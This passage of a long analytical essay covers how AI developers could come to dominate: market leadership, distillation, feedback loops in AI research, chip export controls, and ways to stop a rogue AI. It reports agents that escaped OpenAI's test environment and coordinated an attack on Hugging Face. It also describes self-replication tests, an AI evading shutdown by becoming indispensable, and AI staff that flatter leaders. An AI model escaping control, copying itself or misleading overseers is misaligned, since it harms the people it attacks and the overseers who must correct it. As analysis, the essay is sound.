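The companies at the top may be unusually durable too. Daepp and colleagues found that companies larger at birth lived longer, and that there may be more very old companies than there would be if the risk of dying were the same at every age. A mixture of fragile and sturdy companies would explain the second result. Suppose 90 of 100 companies have a half-life of 5 years and the other 10 have a half-life of 50. After 30 years, one or two of the fragile companies and six or seven of the sturdy ones would remain. The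 average for all 100 would badly understate how much longer the survivors are likely to last.

Empires last much longer. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found the same pattern of constant risk in data covering more than three thousand years. According to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, the data covered 41 empires with an average life of 220 years, which implies that about half had ended within 150 years. A larger study of states, described in an article on Resilience, found instead that the risk of ending rose for two centuries and then stayed high. The larger study is probably the better guide, so states may become more fragile with age, but people living under a new empire still could not count on outliving it.

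### How IBM lost its lead

IBM lost its dominance to a new technology after competitors had failed to beat it directly. In the late 1960s it had roughly 70% of the computer market. Its System/360 range, announced in 1964, ran the same software on small and large mainframes, the room-sized computers that companies then used. Customers could move to a bigger IBM machine cheaply but had to rewrite their programs to leave IBM. General Electric and RCA spent heavily on rival mainframes and gave up in the early 1970s.

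The personal computer weakened IBM's dominance. IBM launched its own in August 1981. To release it quickly, IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell the system to other manufacturers. Compaq announced a compatible machine in 1982, and many others followed. In 1986 Compaq released a computer with Intel's newest processor before IBM did. IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a design that competitors had to pay to copy, but most buyers stayed with the older standard. IBM lost almost $5 billion in 1992 and about $8 billion in 1993. In January 1993 Microsoft's market value passed IBM's.

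IBM kept its lead in mainframes and still sells them. It lost its dominance of computing because most of the industry's growth came from personal computers, whose main parts other companies controlled. The government's long antitrust suit may have helped, since some historians think it made IBM reluctant to control the PC market tightly. The change still took more than a decade, and it left customers with a new dominant supplier, Microsoft. By the end of the 1990s, the government was suing Microsoft for protecting a monopoly.

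A comparable shift in AI might come from a way to train excellent models on ordinary computers, which would make the leading firms' data centres much less valuable.

### Changes of lead among AI models

AI models overtake one another much faster than computer makers did. The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days. Epoch counted even very small improvements, so some of these changes in the lead may be statistical noise.

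The leading company changes less often than the leading model. In a later version of Epoch AI's data, which runs to August 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the record since March 2023. Eight of the 17 new records came from the company that already held the lead. The table lists every time OpenAI lost the lead.

| Model that overtook OpenAI's best | Date | Days until OpenAI led again |
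|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 23 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Anthropic still led at the start of August |

Based on these dates, OpenAI had the top-scoring model for about 86% of the period from March 2023 to June 2026. The last change in the table is also uncertain, because Epoch's earlier calculation put Claude Fable 5 slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and the later one reversed the order.

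Leading on tests falls far short of dominance in the strict sense. OpenAI's share of business spending on language models halved between 2023 and mid-2025, even though it had the best model for most of that period.

### Open-weight models and distillation

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at three months, or 7 points. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was about 5 points behind the leader and roughly matched the best models from four months earlier.

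Public tests may make trailing models look better than they are, because developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would put open-weight models about seven or eight months behind. Some of the difference may arise because testers often use outside companies to run the open models, and those companies may run them badly.

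Either delay is short enough to limit what a leading developer can do. If the developer raised its prices sharply, many customers could switch to an open-weight model almost as good and run it themselves. The developer could not remove this alternative by buying it up or shutting it down, because nobody can recall published weights.

Followers can also learn from the leader through distillation, which means training their models on the answers its models give. A developer doesn't have to discover how to solve hard programming problems if it can collect thousands of worked solutions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million requests for this purpose.

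Distillation is better suited to helping a follower keep up with the leader than overtake it, and it works only while the follower can use the leader's model. A leader can block suspicious accounts or keep its best model for its own staff. Withholding the model would lose it sales, but it might accept the loss if using the model for research was worth more than selling it as a product.

### The price of leading and the value of distribution

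Matching a past model takes much less compute than building a better one. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, DeepSeek's V4-Pro almost equalled GPT-5 with about a seventh of the training compute, but more than eight months later. Part of the saving comes from better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year.

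A leading AI company also has to pay for experiments that fail. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A follower can skip many of those experiments because it can see what worked, but a company that wants to lead has to pay for its own. The compute used to train leading models has also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

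Spending more on training doesn't guarantee a lead. GPT-5 outperformed xAI's Grok 4 a month later with less than a seventh of the training compute, if Epoch's speculative figures are right. But the expense of training keeps most companies from competing for the lead. Some evidence also suggests that new methods bring larger gains on larger training runs. If so, a developer with a small budget could fall behind despite knowing everything the leader knows.

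Google can also put a new model in front of people who never went looking for one. Ramzanali and Thayer point out in an essay for the website ProMarket that more than 43% of Google searches in May 2026 returned an AI summary, from which the user could start a chat. Apple and Google had announced in January that Gemini would power Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones. By August, Gemini had about as many monthly users as ChatGPT. Ramzanali and Thayer add that Google would profit even if Gemini lost, because it owns part of Anthropic and sells computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

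Ramzanali and Thayer want Google broken up and have filed a brief in its search appeal, so they have reason to stress Google's strengths. Google already had most of these advantages in 2022, when ChatGPT took it by surprise. Control of distribution seems better at helping a company recover after falling behind than at stopping rivals from getting ahead. An established company with that control can miss the start of a new technology and still catch up, which IBM could not do in personal computers.

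### How a small lead could grow

High costs and control of distribution have protected companies from competition in many industries. A newer worry is that AI will speed up AI research, so that the company with the best model also improves fastest.

A simple equation shows when this would matter. Let A be a company's AI capability, and suppose it grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1+s)

The left side is how quickly capability rises. The number s determines how the percentage growth rate changes as capability rises. If s is zero, a company with twice the capability gains twice as much each month, so leader and follower grow by the same percentage. If s is positive, percentage growth rises because better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it down. If s is negative, percentage growth falls because the difficulty has the larger effect.

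Now start the leader at 2 and the follower at 1, and let one unit of time pass.

| s | Leader | Follower | Leader's capability divided by follower's | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 0.59 |

The delay is the time between the leader reaching some level and the follower reaching it. It is constant within a row because the follower moves along the same path as the leader, only later. The gap in capability can grow even when the delay in months stays the same. For example, open-weight models could stay four months behind while the progress made in four months grew to several generations.

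With s at 0.5, the leader's capability in the equation also becomes infinite after about 1.4 units of time. Nothing real grows like that for long, so a positive s could describe a period of fast growth but not a permanent state.

The model also assumes that no knowledge passes between the two companies. In practice, researchers change jobs and publish papers, and competitors distil one another's models. If the follower could copy everything the leader had known a quarter of a time unit earlier, the leader's advantage in the last row would be 2.6 to 1 instead of 5.8 to 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and finds that shared improvements can make the whole field accelerate even when no single organisation could do so alone. A leader that relied on others' discoveries in this way would find it harder to widen its lead.

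The model also leaves out chips. Both companies buy computing power from the same few suppliers, who have good reason to keep more than one large customer in business. But a leader that earned more from its better models could outbid the follower for chips, which would widen the gap even if s were zero. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop and think it is already operating inside AI companies.

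### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. They start from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. On their figures, a 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points. If each point made AI research 15% more productive, that gain would raise research productivity by about 1%, and 1% more research effort yields roughly another 1% gain in efficiency. The process would then just sustain itself, and a productivity gain of more than 15% per point would make it accelerate.

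The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so each 1% gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of only about 0.6%, and later gains would shrink until the effect died out. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the feedback further below the threshold.

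However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and they think the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The leading score on Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, with no visible acceleration yet. That rise required rapidly growing amounts of compute. If each point represents the same percentage gain, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it amounts to steady exponential growth. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, though this was a self-assessment. These signs are only partly reassuring, because *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate.

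*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, covers a later stage, when AI does all the research. Acceleration would then depend mainly on how much efficiency developers gain from extra research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put this number at about 1, while Davidson and Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Any value above 1 would mean acceleration at first, but the range is wide enough that progress could also slow down. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60% chance that full automation would produce more than three years of progress in less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

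Limited compute could slow even fully automated research, because a company with a million AI researchers would still have to run their experiments on the chips it had. Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost $1 billion each, and AI makes the first almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, but AI can save little more until it learns to improve the second step. The first company to make such a gain would pull ahead for a while, but its rivals could catch up once they found the same improvement.

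Forecasters have mostly expected AI progress to fall short of an explosion. In a 2025 survey by the testing organisation METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. Effective compute is a measure that combines more chips with better methods. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an unusually good record, gave 8%.

### Outgrowing everyone else

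In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson extends the argument to whole economies, arguing that a country ahead in AI and robotics might come to produce most of the world's output without conquering anyone. When every economy grows by the same percentage, a country with a quarter of world output keeps a quarter. But if machines could do all the work, including research and building more machines, a bigger economy might grow by a larger percentage than a smaller one. The advantage from a one-year head start would then increase every year. A company might do something similar if, instead of selling access to its best AI systems, it used them to run its own businesses.

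Earlier technological leaders found it hard to keep their advantage to themselves. Britain industrialised first and tried to protect its lead. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and banned the export of many machines until 1843, but workers and machines left anyway. By 1913 the United States and Germany were both manufacturing more than Britain. AI might spread even faster, because a thief can copy a model's weights in minutes, whereas a steam-powered factory took years to build and needed trained staff to run.

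Growth on this scale would also need mines, power stations, factories and land, many of which other countries own and could refuse to sell. A company's own government could also tax it, regulate it or take it over long before it outgrew the national economy. Cunningham and colleagues think political and social barriers could stop an acceleration that was technically possible, and note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

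These objections are strongest if the growth takes decades. They would matter less if the leader gained a large advantage within months, before others could copy its methods or agree on a response. Davidson's case therefore depends heavily on s staying positive as the growth spreads from software, which a company can change quickly, to factories and power stations. Current estimates put s below zero even for software, which is the easier part.

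### Displacing a firm or the whole group

Competition has so far displaced many models and, for short periods, the company in first place, but it has not displaced the leading group. Two well-funded companies outside that group, Meta and xAI, came close to the lead and then fell further behind. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was about 1 point behind the leader on Epoch's index in July 2024, but Llama 4 was almost 12 points behind nine months later. xAI's Grok 4 came within a point of the lead in July 2025, but Grok 4.5 was more than 8 points behind a year later.

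Three close competitors protect customers, since none can raise prices or cut quality very far without losing business. A change of leader does much less to limit the leading developers' combined power, because the same investors own parts of several of them and all of them depend on much the same chips. The lead has also stayed in one country. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

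The leading firms might still lose their position if open-weight models became good enough for most work. A hospital or a law firm may not need the best model, and if enough customers decided they could do without it, the leaders would struggle to pay for ever larger training runs. This seems more likely than a sudden discovery that makes big data centres unnecessary, because it requires only that open-weight developers continue to follow the leaders' progress.

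Open-weight developers who distil the leading firms' models may not be able to keep up, because they need access to those models. If AI research accelerated, the leaders would have a stronger reason to keep their best models for their own use. The followers would then lose the outputs they train on, just as each month of delay began to put them further behind.

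## Cutting off chips, power and data centres

The leading AI developers compete with each other, but they all train their models on chips from a few factories, in data centres that can each use as much electricity as a city. Whoever controls the chips, data centres or electricity could in principle stop any of the developers, or all of them at once. A government with that control could also stop an AI system that was acting on its own, if it could find the machines the system was running on.

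### The supply line

Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. TSMC uses these machines in Taiwan to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that they don't sit idle. Three companies make almost all of this memory.

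| Supply | Main holders | Governments that can reach it | How long the target lasts without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States | Years, because chip factories keep the machines they have, though these need regular servicing |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Several years on the chips already installed |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | United States | Several years on the chips already installed |
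| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Several years on installed chips, but production of new ones stops when stocks run out, probably within months |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States and the country where the data centre stands | A running model stops at once, and its owner has to find another host |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Local, state and national governments | Minutes on batteries and often a day or two on diesel generators, but much longer with a private power station |

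The United States appears in most rows because foreign factories rely on American technology, and American law restricts what they may make with it. In 2020 these restrictions stopped TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei, whose revenue fell by almost 29% the following year. Huawei survived, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory use their positions in the chip supply chain against American AI companies, but both rely on the United States for their defence.

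Cutting off new chips works slowly. Suppose a developer can't buy any more chips, while rivals that started with the same computing power double theirs every year. Its models run as well as before, but it has a quarter of its rivals' computing power after two years and an eighth after three. Cutting off electricity or cloud computing works much faster, but a company with data centres in several countries can move some of its work. Towns and states that refuse new data centres mostly affect where a company can expand.

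### Export controls on chips

American export controls on AI chips are the only such cut-off in regular use. They began in October 2022 and target China as a whole, so they limit Chinese developers and may help American ones keep their lead.

The controls have changed several times. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed, including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on exports to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use.

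China's government then blocked most of the chips because it wanted Chinese technology companies to buy domestic ones. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, although it had reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related products to Chinese customers in the previous quarter. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), a Georgetown University researcher said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped.

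Chinese companies can also rent remote access to chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Some chips may also have entered China illegally. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

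On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict the renting of advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in about 20 other restricted countries, computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek said it used about 2.8 million chip-hours on similar chips to train its V3 model in 2024, which 750 chips could supply in about five months. A company below the limit could still train a respectable model, but it would struggle to match the most advanced ones.

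The effect of the controls is hard to measure. A shortage of chips is probably one reason Chinese models trail American ones, although American developers have also spent more. Singh reports a claim by a former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be exported to China. If he is right, the controls made those chips harder to get but did not keep them from the companies that most wanted them.

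The controls seem to have delayed Chinese developers but also given China a strong reason to make its own chips. Further American restrictions will matter less as it succeeds. Nvidia says other customers are waiting for everything it can make, so for now the controls cost it little. If demand fell, a government might find them harder to keep in place.

### Noticing a rogue system and deciding to stop it

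Export controls do not stop a system that is already running. To remove it, people have to notice that something is wrong, decide to act, find every copy, disconnect them all and confirm that none is left. OpenAI's security breach of July 2026 shows how long the first two steps can take even when the system is still on its developer's own computers.

The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

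| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Earliest sign of trouble that OpenAI later found in its records |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after an internal service failed |
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
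| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement |

Hugging Face cut off the attacker's access on 13 July, two days after it entered the company's main systems, according to the blogger Dubach. Hugging Face could see that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, did not know who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its models nine days after the attack began, almost eight weeks after its own team had seen the first signs. The people handling the July investigation did not know how much that team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

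OpenAI could decide quickly to stop the tests because it owned them. Governments would probably take longer. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could work out an international response. A government reading Hugging Face's disclosure between 16 and 20 July would have had to consider whether the cause was criminals, a foreign state or a test gone wrong, and each calls for a different response.

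### Copies outside the owner's control

OpenAI could handle the later steps because the model was running on the company's own chips. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed other training and tightened its security. If a system copied its weights to other people's machines, investigators would need the help of every company or person whose machine held a copy, perhaps in dozens of countries.

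Confirming success would then be the hardest step. Suppose there are 500 copies and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one. They would miss five on average and have less than a 1% chance of finding all 500. If those five doubled in number every month, there would be 500 again in under seven months.

A large model is harder to hide than a small one. A model with a trillion weights needs about 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold it in memory. A 30-billion-weight model compressed to half a byte per weight takes up about 15 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming computer. The hardest copies to find would therefore tend to be the least capable, at least until small models improve.

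The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves across the internet. Its tasks include passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tasks, while two models in mid-2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

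AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence undetected. It does not claim that a model that passes each separate test could complete the whole process. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

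More recent tests have covered the whole process. In a study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, some models followed instructions to break into another computer and copy an AI model onto it. The researchers had left security flaws for the models to find. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". He also thinks real companies would probably notice 100 gigabytes moving through their networks each time the AI reached a new computer.

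In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of self-replication involving poorly secured household devices, such as Android TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but struggled to complete the full sequence, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Stronger models completed it when Anthropic removed some security steps. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Anthropic expects them to complete the sequence by the end of 2026. It expects small models that carry their own weights to follow soon afterwards. A program that copies itself without its weights presumably still relies on a model running somewhere else, which someone could switch off.

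Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly, which would give defenders some time. Cloud companies could use that time to check their customers more carefully. The November chip rule already requires data centres to investigate who owns the companies they serve. A similar check might expose an AI system that rented computing power under a false name, though it would not find one using stolen computers.

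### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied what the United States could do if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He considered only methods that could have worldwide reach and that the country might carry out quickly on its own. He found three such methods and had doubts about all of them.

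The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground, but the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. A windowless, metal-clad building can weaken the pulse tenfold, so many data centres might survive. The explosions could also wreck power grids that people need, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack and fire back.

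Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading further and keep its copies from coordinating. One way is to stop the large network companies from telling one another where to send traffic, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Another is to shut down the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are American. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

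Cutting the internet's physical connections would be more thorough, but networks meet at over 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points and some important cables could disrupt most traffic. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services and the people trying to find the AI, and it would not delete any copies of the AI.

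The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some could copy themselves onto the same computers and use up the processing power, while others could find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, partly because the programs searching for the rogue AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But nobody has built such programs, and one with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might itself escape human control.

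Vermeer concludes that governments should prevent such a crisis and agree on a joint response in advance. His pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide, which no known system has done. He did not study local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but he thinks they would probably be better when investigators know where the AI is. Helping investigators find a rogue system early therefore seems more useful than preparing for nuclear explosions in space.

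### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also threaten to cut off a rival's AI project before it produces a dominant system. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major powers may soon deter one another this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War theory that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return.

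The reasoning starts from the fear that one state could use a far more capable AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals would rather stop its AI project than live under its power, and could already do so, for example with cyberattacks on its data centres. If the first state expects sabotage, it gains little by racing ahead and may accept limits instead. Hendrycks and his colleagues say they are describing this situation, not calling for attacks. They want to make it stable, for instance by having states say clearly what would provoke sabotage and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

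Dangerous AI development is hard to detect. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A breakthrough might also come from better software, which requires no new building. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, so a foreign intelligence service could easily miss a decisive step. A state that noticed a rival's breakthrough too late might have no effective response left, whereas a Cold War state that saw missiles coming could still retaliate.

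Sabotage could also start a war, especially if it involved bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Even covert sabotage, which looks less dangerous, could do so if the victim blamed the wrong country or mistook an ordinary fault for an attack. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3.1 model, or about eight a day. A saboteur could hide among so many faults, but a threat deters a state only if the state knows who is making it and believes they will carry it out.

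A state could protect a project by spreading it over many data centres, putting some underground and keeping copies of the weights elsewhere. Sabotage would then delay the project but not end it. If a state is six months ahead and an attack sets it back three, it is still three months ahead and has more reason to hide its next data centre.

Threats of sabotage might still slow a country that needed several years and enormous, visible data centres to build a dominant AI. They seem much less likely to work against a fast advance in software. They would also do little to constrain a company that dominated its own country, because foreign governments would have no authority over it and its own government would probably treat sabotage as an attack on the state.

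*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) suggests making the United States more resilient to whatever advanced AI brings, without trying to restrict AI development. This avoids the risks of sabotage, but a dominant developer or state would keep its position.

### When switching off hurts the people who order it

All these measures become more disruptive as people come to rely on AI. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, and some organisations needed days to recover. Losing an AI system that helped run hospitals, process payments and plan military supplies could cause more harm, and a government that switched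 it off would have to keep it off until someone had found the fault.

A simple calculation shows how this changes the decision. Let p be the chance that a system will cause a disaster if it stays on, H the cost of the disaster and C the cost of switching the system off. Switching it off is worthwhile on average if

p × H > C

If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a shutdown $10 billion, officials should act once they think there is a 1% chance of disaster. If dependence on AI raises the cost of a shutdown to $300 billion, they should wait until they think the chance is above 30%. By then the evidence might be overwhelming, or the disaster might already have begun.

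Officials might wait even longer than this, because a shutdown would do immediate and certain harm and they would get the blame. Some of them would also be using the system. A defence ministry that planned its operations with an AI model would have to give up the model during a crisis, when it most wanted help. The order against Fable 5 did not test this, because the model had been publicly available for only three days.

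A company could make itself harder to shut down by selling its product to hospitals, banks and armies, even if it had no plan to escape control. An AI system pursuing its own goals could gain the same protection by being useful, without copying itself anywhere. In Vermeer's most dangerous scenario, the system is already closely integrated with important infrastructure.

Governments can act in advance to reduce the disruption a shutdown would cause. They could require hospitals and banks to keep a second supplier, or an open-weight model on their own machines, and to practise working without their main system for several days. Since January 2025 the European Union has required banks to keep plans for leaving their most important technology suppliers. But a second supplier would not help if it used the same faulty model or the same data centre. Backups also cost money every year and may never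 be needed, so organisations have a reason to let them lapse unless someone checks.

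## Human limits that weakened earlier powers, and what automation changes

Earlier powers often weakened even when nobody could cut off their supplies. Their orders changed as they passed down the ranks, their soldiers and officials refused to act, their leaders died, and they needed work and taxes from the people they ruled. These problems all come from relying on other people. A company or government with a few people at the top and AI systems doing nearly all the other work might avoid them.

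No such organisation exists yet. By the developers' own figures, people still directed most AI research in 2026, even at the companies best placed to automate it. The productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported could let a company do the same work with far fewer people, but it would still need some.

### Orders that change on the way down

In 1784 Parliament barred the East India Company's governor-general from starting wars of conquest without orders from London. But a letter took about six months to reach Calcutta, and a reply took as long. Lord Wellesley, who governed from 1798 to 1805, conquered large parts of India over the directors' written objections. His wars helped cause the debts that weakened the Company before 1813.

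Orders can also go wrong without distance or disobedience. The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this to explain why companies do not grow for ever. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If that fraction is a at every step, then after k steps

control = a^k

If each step down a chain of command preserves 90% of the original intention, 81% remains after two steps and 59% after five. The number of steps depends on how many people each manager can supervise. If each manager supervises ten people, five steps are enough to direct 100,000 workers.

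Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. In one chain, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a cat even though none of them had any reason to mislead the next person.

To see how this limits a company's size, suppose a worker who did exactly what the head of the company wanted would add $100 a day, and wages, including managers', come to $60 a day per worker.

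| Steps | Workers | Daily profit at 90% per step | Daily profit at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | $12,900 | $37,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | $56,100 | $361,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | loss of $95,100 | $3.5 million |

If each step preserves 90% of the head's intention, the company should stop at 10,000 workers, because a fifth step would turn its profit into a loss. If each step preserves 99%, five steps still preserve 95%, and the company could keep adding steps up to about fifty, though something else would limit its size long before then.

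AI staff could plausibly bring a company closer to the right-hand column. AI managers could pass on the head's exact words, and copies of one model would tend to interpret them the same way.

Calvo and Wellisz disputed Williamson's result in 1978, arguing that the limit disappears if workers can't tell when someone is watching them. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that good monitoring could stop errors from building up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reject both arguments, the second because a copy can never be more accurate than its original. That is true when each person works only from the previous person's copy. But an AI worker at the bottom of a hierarchy could read the head's original order as well as its manager's version, so it would not have to rely on a chain of copies.

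Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated how communication inside an organisation changes over time. They concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a completely stable environment, because the people at the top no longer receive enough accurate information to work out what has gone wrong. Their result depends on some information being lost in every exchange. AI staff might lose so little that the organisation would take a very long time to become uncontrollable.

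AI helps less with getting information up to the people in charge. Williamson pointed out that the head of a growing company has no more hours than before and can learn about a new division only by learning less about the old ones. Someone with a million AI workers would depend almost entirely on their summaries. The economist Kenneth Boulding warned in 1966 that the heads of large, authoritarian organisations risked "operating in purely imaginary worlds". AI staff that tended to tell the boss what he wanted to hear would increase that risk.

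Another weakness of AI staff is that copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. If 100,000 clerks misread an order, they will misread it in different ways, and some will notice that their colleagues are doing something else. Current models also sometimes go well beyond their instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that AI staff would carry out 99% of a leader's intentions at each step of a long, complicated job.

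### Soldiers and officials who refuse

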